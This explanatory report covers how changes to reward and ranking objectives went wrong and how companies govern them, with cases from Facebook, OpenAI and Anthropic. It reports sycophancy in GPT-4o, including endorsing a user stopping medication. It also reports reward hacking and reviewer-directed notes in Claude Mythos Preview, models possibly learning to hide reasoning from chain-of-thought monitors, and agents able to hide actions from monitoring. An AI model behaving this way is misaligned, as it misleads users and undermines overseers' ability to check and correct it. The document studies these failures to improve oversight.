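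*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers in language models. At the same level of skill on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they could do before. The amount of forgetting closely tracked the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task. This gives developers another reason to watch the divergence when they change an objective, even if they don't penalise it.

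In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues compared copies of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on different amounts of text. After the same instruction tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to change during pretraining, so the same fine-tuning does more damage. The effect of a new objective can therefore depend on how long the model trained on the old one.

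## What happened when companies changed the objectives of systems in use?

Pan and colleagues could measure the true reward because they had written it. A company that changes a product's objective has no such measure, so it usually learns of a flaw from users, staff or a later audit. We know enough about four cases to follow each from the change to the response: Facebook's 2018 change to how it ranked posts, two changes to rewards at OpenAI, and a mistake at Anthropic and OpenAI that let graders read text they should not have seen.

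### Facebook's points for comments and emojis

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered the News Feed, the personalised list of posts each user scrolls through. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, announced that the company would predict which posts might start conversations between friends and show them higher up. Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

The point values behind it became public in 2021, after internal documents reached the press. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5 points, and a significant comment or message was worth 30 points. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

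These were ranking weights, not example weights in a training loss. Facebook could change them to reorder the feed without altering any model's parameters. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. A family photo gets 100 likes and 2 significant comments, while a divisive article gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 8 significant comments. At one point per interaction, the photo scores 102 and the article 38. With Facebook's points, the photo scores 160 and the article 310. The score is still a proxy that people can exploit, but here publishers and political parties, not a model, adapted to it.

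Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in the documents, a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. The company chose the weights quickly. CNN Business quotes an internal note on how to set them by rigorous research "in a little over one month". To set them, Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of users and analysed its own data. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested several versions before launch, and that the change was not a "sea change" because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares.

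When Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, one employee warned that this could favour controversial posts, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

The 2018 change mostly worked by its own measures. In tests that August, time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, many users surveyed by Facebook's data scientists that summer thought their feeds had got worse.

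In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the ranking rewarded his company's most divisive posts. He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices more prominent. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that, according to one Polish party's social media team, the new ranking had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative.

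Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. This is weaker evidence because the period began in autumn 2017, before the change and just after clashes over Catalan independence.

Facebook's staff proposed several remedies, including removing a boost for posts that users were likely to pass on through long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it to other topics. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was therefore using MSI, the proxy it was trying to repair, to judge the repair. In August 2021 it announced wider tests of a ranking that put less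 emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Facebook also took years to lower the emoji weights. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, which summarises Washington Post reporting, says that in 2019, at the last moment, Facebook dropped a proposal to cut them. That year its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. By the end of 2020, an angry reaction counted for nothing, "haha" and "wow" for 1.5 likes, and "love" and "sad" for 2. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* gives these figures and notes that Facebook had originally given all five emojis the same weight, contrary to the common misreading that it had singled out anger.

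Accounts of the intermediate steps conflict. Techdirt says that in 2018 Facebook cut only the angry emoji's weight, to four times that of a like, but an article linked by the newsletter Canal Meio says all the emojis still had equal weights in January 2020. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before. If so, this fix did not cause the loss of engagement that Zuckerberg had feared from the other one.

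Facebook disputed the newspaper's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, denied that the company ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good. His specific examples concern vaccines and well-being, not the ranking of posts. A spokesman made the more relevant point that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The documents are good evidence that the weights affected what some publishers and parties chose to post, but much weaker evidence about their effect on political division as a whole.

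### A thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists users' reports from the time, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

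According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

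Policies A and B from the previous section show how this can happen. A, which corrects users, gets more reward than B, which flatters them, only while the weight on accuracy is above 0.6. Suppose the weight starts at 0.68 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.03. A is still the better policy after any one change (0.65) or any two (0.62), but B is better after all three (0.59). OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, so it could have seen a switch like this only in its tests of the combined model.

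The model did well on most of those tests, including standard sets of questions and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. But one measure in OpenAI's A/B tests is users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ratings, so flattery could help it pass.

Some of the people who tested the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it, but none of the pre-launch checks tested for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked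 it.

This time the company noticed the problem within days. After monitoring early use and feedback over the weekend, it decided by Sunday 27 April that the model's behaviour was not good enough. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

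OpenAI then promised to change its process for approving updates:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good.
- Tests before launch will cover sycophancy, and hands-on testing will have more influence on the decision.
- Some updates will go first to users who volunteer to test them.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

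Only the second promise would have directly addressed the missing test. The first matters more for the next unexpected problem, because it lets the company act on a tester's unease before a test exists. But managers would still have to be willing to delay a model that most users seem to like.

### A reward for nerdiness, and then goblins

OpenAI's next published case began with a feature that let users choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, Nerdy, told the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and OpenAI rewarded the model during training for answering in that style. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that this reward unintentionally gave high scores to metaphors about creatures.

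Nobody at OpenAI knew about this when they added the reward, and no drop in a test score or jump in a training metric revealed it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

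Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response elsewhere. The personality's instructions to use playful language could explain part of this.

To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward favoured answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. We would expect about half if the reward had no preference. The percentage doesn't measure how much the words raised an answer's score.

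The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, although the model received the Nerdy reward only when the instructions were present. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if goblins went from 1 answer in 100 to 5 in 100 with the instructions, they might go from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 without them.

Reinforcement learning rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention them more often. Developers then used some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and OpenAI thinks this reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

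In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for the reward's role is better than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared the reward's scores for similar answers. How much each route contributed to the spread is less clear. GPT-5.5 might have learned the habit from old answers in its fine-tuning data, from the reward before OpenAI removed it, or from both. The fall in mentions after March doesn't settle this, because withdrawing a personality that accounted for two-thirds of the mentions could reduce the total by up to two-thirds without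 any change in the model.

When developers reuse a model's answers as training data, deleting a reward does not undo its effects. The developers also have to find the answers that the reward influenced, including any they have already passed on to the next model.

### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is cheating or intends to cause harm. If the grader that assigns rewards in training also sees the chain of thought, the model can earn a higher reward by writing reasoning that looks better, so the text may become a less reliable record of what the model is doing. At two companies, some graders received the chain of thought by mistake. The reward could then depend on text that was not supposed to affect it, even though nobody had decided to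 change the objective.

In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

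Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. In one test, the model had to carry out a side task without revealing it in a long chain of thought. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for previous models. This comparison cannot isolate the error's effect, because new models differ from old ones in many ways and at least two earlier models had the same error.

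OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026. It found the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect when a grader has access to the chain of thought (CoT). For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw a draft of OpenAI's post, gives the details in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

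OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and found no difference on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

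Redwood Research published the harshest criticism of Anthropic, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, before OpenAI's disclosure. An earlier, separate error had exposed the chain of thought in a small share of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should then have changed its process to prevent a repeat. Redwood also lists Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning graders could see, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

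Redwood suggests that someone reading 100 randomly chosen inputs to the graders would probably have caught the larger error. We can check this by calculating the chance that such a sample includes at least one affected episode.

| Error | Share of episodes affected | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% | under 1% |

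The reader would also have to know that the chain of thought should not be there. Redwood guesses that several teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it calls this wild speculation. For small errors, it proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in a saved episode and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process to catch most such faults before training would take one person a couple of weeks.

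Redwood's main concern is that a company planning to rely on safety tests must be sure it trained its models as intended. It does not claim that these errors made the current models dangerous, and it notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety relies little on the chain of thought.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. He still worried about rare events that OpenAI's measures could miss. For example, if a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in about 15 of every million attempts overall (the review's figure of 150 is an arithmetic error). Training might then teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the general measure at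 all. He put the chance of an effect like this at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately exposed the chain of thought to graders. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any of the released models, and they did not produce the changes OpenAI was looking for. The review accepts this result for the properties OpenAI tested, but notes that a habit of occasionally mentioning harmful goals might disappear faster. Knowing the scale of OpenAI's training would help settle this, but the company treats it as a commercial secret.

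### Relying on the companies' own diagnoses

In the three cases from AI companies, the explanation comes mainly from the company that made the mistake. OpenAI called its account of the GPT-4o update an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It could measure the effect of the thumbs-up reward by training the same update again without it, but its account describes no such experiment. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the original system prompt had unintended effects, which would be a separate cause from the reward.

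The remedies, like the causes, are hard to check. In July 2025, three months after the GPT-4o update, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. Georgetown Law was also still asking who had approved the release.

Even well-informed outsiders can misjudge how a company trains its models. Redwood Research, while criticizing Anthropic, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. OpenAI's scan later showed that OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. Redwood's later review was more useful because OpenAI shared a draft and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. But the review still depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose, and the reviewer wrote that the post would not convince someone who assumed the company was selecting its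 evidence.

The evidence about Facebook came from leaked documents, so the company did not control which ones became public. But reporters chose what to quote, and Clegg accused them of picking quotations that made complex questions look simple.

We also can't use these cases to estimate how often a changed objective goes wrong, because companies seldom publish an account of a change that went well. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and each could include many small adjustments to training. The published failures are also limited to those that somebody noticed. Users could spot an unusual word like "goblin", and OpenAI could count it, but if a new reward had made the model slightly less likely to express uncertainty, there might have been no complaints to investigate.

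## Who approves, records and checks changes to an objective?

OpenAI tested its changes to GPT-4o one at a time before combining them. It removed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins only after the next model had started training. Engineers in older industries guard against such mistakes with change control, a set procedure for proposing, approving, testing and reversing a change. For a training objective, change control would require a named owner, a stated reason, a versioned record of weights and rewards, a test of the combined change, a stopping rule and a way to reverse the change.

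### One change of weight, from proposal to reversal

Take the earlier model that can either correct its users or flatter them. Its reward gives accuracy a weight of 0.68 and users' approval the other 0.32. Users find the answers cold, so a team wants to lower the weight on accuracy to 0.65. Its record might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | One named manager, who cannot be the only approver |
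| Reason | Users rate correct answers as cold; the team expects better ratings and no loss of accuracy |
| Record | Version 15: accuracy 0.68 → 0.65, approval 0.32 → 0.35, from step 20,000, with the versions of both reward models |
| Test | Train a model with this change and every other pending change, then measure accuracy and flattery |
| Stopping rule | Pause if accuracy on 1,000 new questions falls below 87% |
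| Way back | A copy of the model from step 20,000, and a list of datasets that contain its later answers |

If two other teams are each waiting to cut the weight on accuracy by another 0.03, the three changes together make flattery the highest-reward policy, as in the GPT-4o example. The total reward would rise slightly as the model switched to flattery, so the stopping rule has to use a measure that isn't part of the reward. If true accuracy is 90%, the score will fall below 87% by chance about once in 1,000 checks, so a run with 50 checks has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm.

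The record includes the reward models because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. If someone replaces the approval model with one whose scores are twice as large, the weights of 0.65 and 0.35 have the same effect as 0.48 and 0.52 did before. Flattery then earns the higher reward, even though the weights haven't changed.

The team needs the saved copy and the list of datasets because restoring the old weight may not undo what the model has learned and won't remove its answers from other models' training data.

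### Reward Reports

The most detailed published template for such a record comes from Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. Existing documents, such as model cards, describe a model at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues wanted a document that developers would keep revising as a system and its surroundings changed. It has six sections:

- **System details:** who runs the system, and the dates over which this reward is active.
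- **Optimization intent:** the goal, the measures in the reward, the measures deliberately left out of it for oversight, and known cases of reward hacking.
- **Institutional interface:** who the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
- **Implementation:** how the developers built the reward and scaled its terms, whether they reweight or discard data, and any tricks with a large effect, such as a hard-coded curriculum.
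- **Evaluation:** tests before release, and how far their results apply to real use.
- **System maintenance:** how often to revisit the report, which events should prompt an early review, and a change log.

The change log records when the developers updated the system, why, and what they had learned since the last report. In the invented case, the reward would include a measure of approval, and flattery would be measured for oversight. The field on scaling would also show the problem with the new approval model.

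A Reward Report records changes better than it controls them. An oversight measure that crosses a safety threshold can trigger a review of the report, but the template has no field for pausing training or returning to an earlier model. The template also does not require anyone's approval, although the example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, includes questions about who could veto its operation and what outputs would force Meta to take it offline.

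The other three examples cover DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and Project Flow, which controls simulated traffic. Gilbert and colleagues worked with BlenderBot's designers and set up a public collection for further reports. These reports are demonstrations by researchers, so they are weak evidence that a company would keep such a report up to date while competing to release its next model.

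### What the law requires

Three sets of rules come close to requiring a record of the objective.

| Rule | Who sees the record | Is a change during training covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Only as part of a general description, due when the model goes on the market |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Anyone who reads the platform's terms | No, only the way the platform ranks content |
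| US rules on change control plans for medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with a summary for the public | Yes, if the plan includes retraining |

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what the developer of a general-purpose model must document, including "what the model is designed to optimise for" and the reasons for key design choices. The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must update their documentation when relevant details change, including for new versions of a model, and keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.

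The Code's *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key decisions. Its sample answer describes all of post-training in one sentence, as ten epochs of training on human preferences to make the model more useful and align it with human values. An answer with so little detail would not show a change from 0.68 to 0.65. Companies that build products on the model receive neither the description of training nor the reasons for decisions, though they may be the first to notice that the model's behaviour has changed.

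For the most powerful models, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", where applicable. But it gives no outsider a say before a company changes a reward. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the AI Act and a California law, applies risk assessments to released models and to some internal uses.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act is more specific about weights. Online platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". Facebook would have to explain that comments between friends matter more than likes, and why, but the article doesn't mention numerical values such as 30 points for a comment. Other articles come closer to providing a check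 on the change itself. The largest platforms must assess the risks before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on them, and regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it.

The FDA can approve changes before anyone makes them. Under a 2022 law, the maker of a medical device doesn't need a new submission for a change that is "consistent with a predetermined change control plan" the agency has already authorised. In its guidance for software that uses AI, the FDA expects a plan to have three parts:

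1. a description of the planned changes;
2. a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, including those of combining several changes.

This covers most of the elements in the invented record. But the plan controls which updates reach patients, so the maker can still try a reward and abandon it during development without telling the agency. The approach also depends on a narrow task and a clear measure of success, such as how often software detects a tumour, and a general chatbot has neither.

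### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic describes a way back that worked. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also piling on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, returned to a copy from before the model had learned this, and changed the training environments. (An environment is a task together with the code that scores it.)

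By that spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training, and rewards and environments now have to meet an agreed specification.

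The new process still depended on people acting on its warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In a later assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

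OpenAI proposed a more formal procedure on 29 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI wants a similar argument before a major reinforcement learning run begins. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the main controls:

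- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run.
- The executives responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- Staff can trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers.

The veto is a change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can reject its advice. Tracing later uses would have helped with the goblins. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommends reviewing training data, keeping the model's reasoning away from automated graders and storing unalterable records of what agents did. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the proposal is partly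 a statement of intent.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI has also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and staying within its permissions. With GPT-4o, the company had overridden its testers' doubts because users liked the model.

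These accounts describe approval for a run or a stage, but none mentions a new approval when someone changes a reward weight partway through. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff must pause the affected activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The monitors look for data theft, unauthorised access and similar actions, so a model slowly learning to flatter would probably not set them off.

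Two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their findings concern security and monitoring and include little about who approves a reward.

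OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits mainly on perplexity, along with other tests. A new reward weight can change how a model treats its users without making it better at predicting text, so such a change might not trigger the requirement.

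### Approving a rule instead of each value

The invented record is designed for cases where a person chooses each new weight. An adaptive rule can change the weights at every step, perhaps 100,000 times in a run, which is too often for anyone to approve each value. People can approve only the rule and its limits, but a useful check is still possible.

Suppose a rule lets the weight on accuracy vary between 0.62 and 0.75, and correcting users is the best policy at both ends of that range. Each policy's total reward changes linearly with the weight, so a policy that is best at both ends is also best everywhere in between. If the range were 0.55 to 0.75, different policies would be best at the two ends, and the approvers should reject or narrow the range. With several weights, the developers have to check every combination of extremes, which is 8 for three independent weights and 1,024 for ten.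 Training may not reach the best policy, so the developers still need to test the finished model.

An approved rule for changing a coefficient needs upper and lower limits on its value as well as a limit on how fast it can change. Ziegler and colleagues' rule for the divergence penalty could raise β by at most 2% per update, but 350 such increases would make β about 1,000 times its starting value.

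Approvers also need to be able to read the rule. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes rewards that OpenAI has used since GPT-4, built from short statements about an answer, such as "being judgmental". When a safety policy changes, staff can edit the rules, and a reviewer can see what they changed. A reward model trained on human ratings has no such rules to read, so approvers have to judge it by testing it.

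Recording the values an adaptive rule used often takes little storage. Ten source weights recorded at each of 100,000 steps make a million numbers, which fit in a few megabytes. There are too many weights on individual tokens to record them all, but developers can record each source's share of the total weight.

The usual training log can't replace these records. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes a model trained to write records for checking chest X-ray reports. Its training used dynamic sampling, and the logged reward covered only the groups that passed its filter. That reward averaged between 0.50 and 0.54 in every run and could not show what the model had learned.

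In the same experiment, three runs used an identical reward but developed differently. In two, the model's records grew longer as training went on. In the third, they shrank to 167 tokens before growing again, and the model moved furthest from the original. Someone who had approved every number in that reward would still have had to test each trained model to find out what it did.
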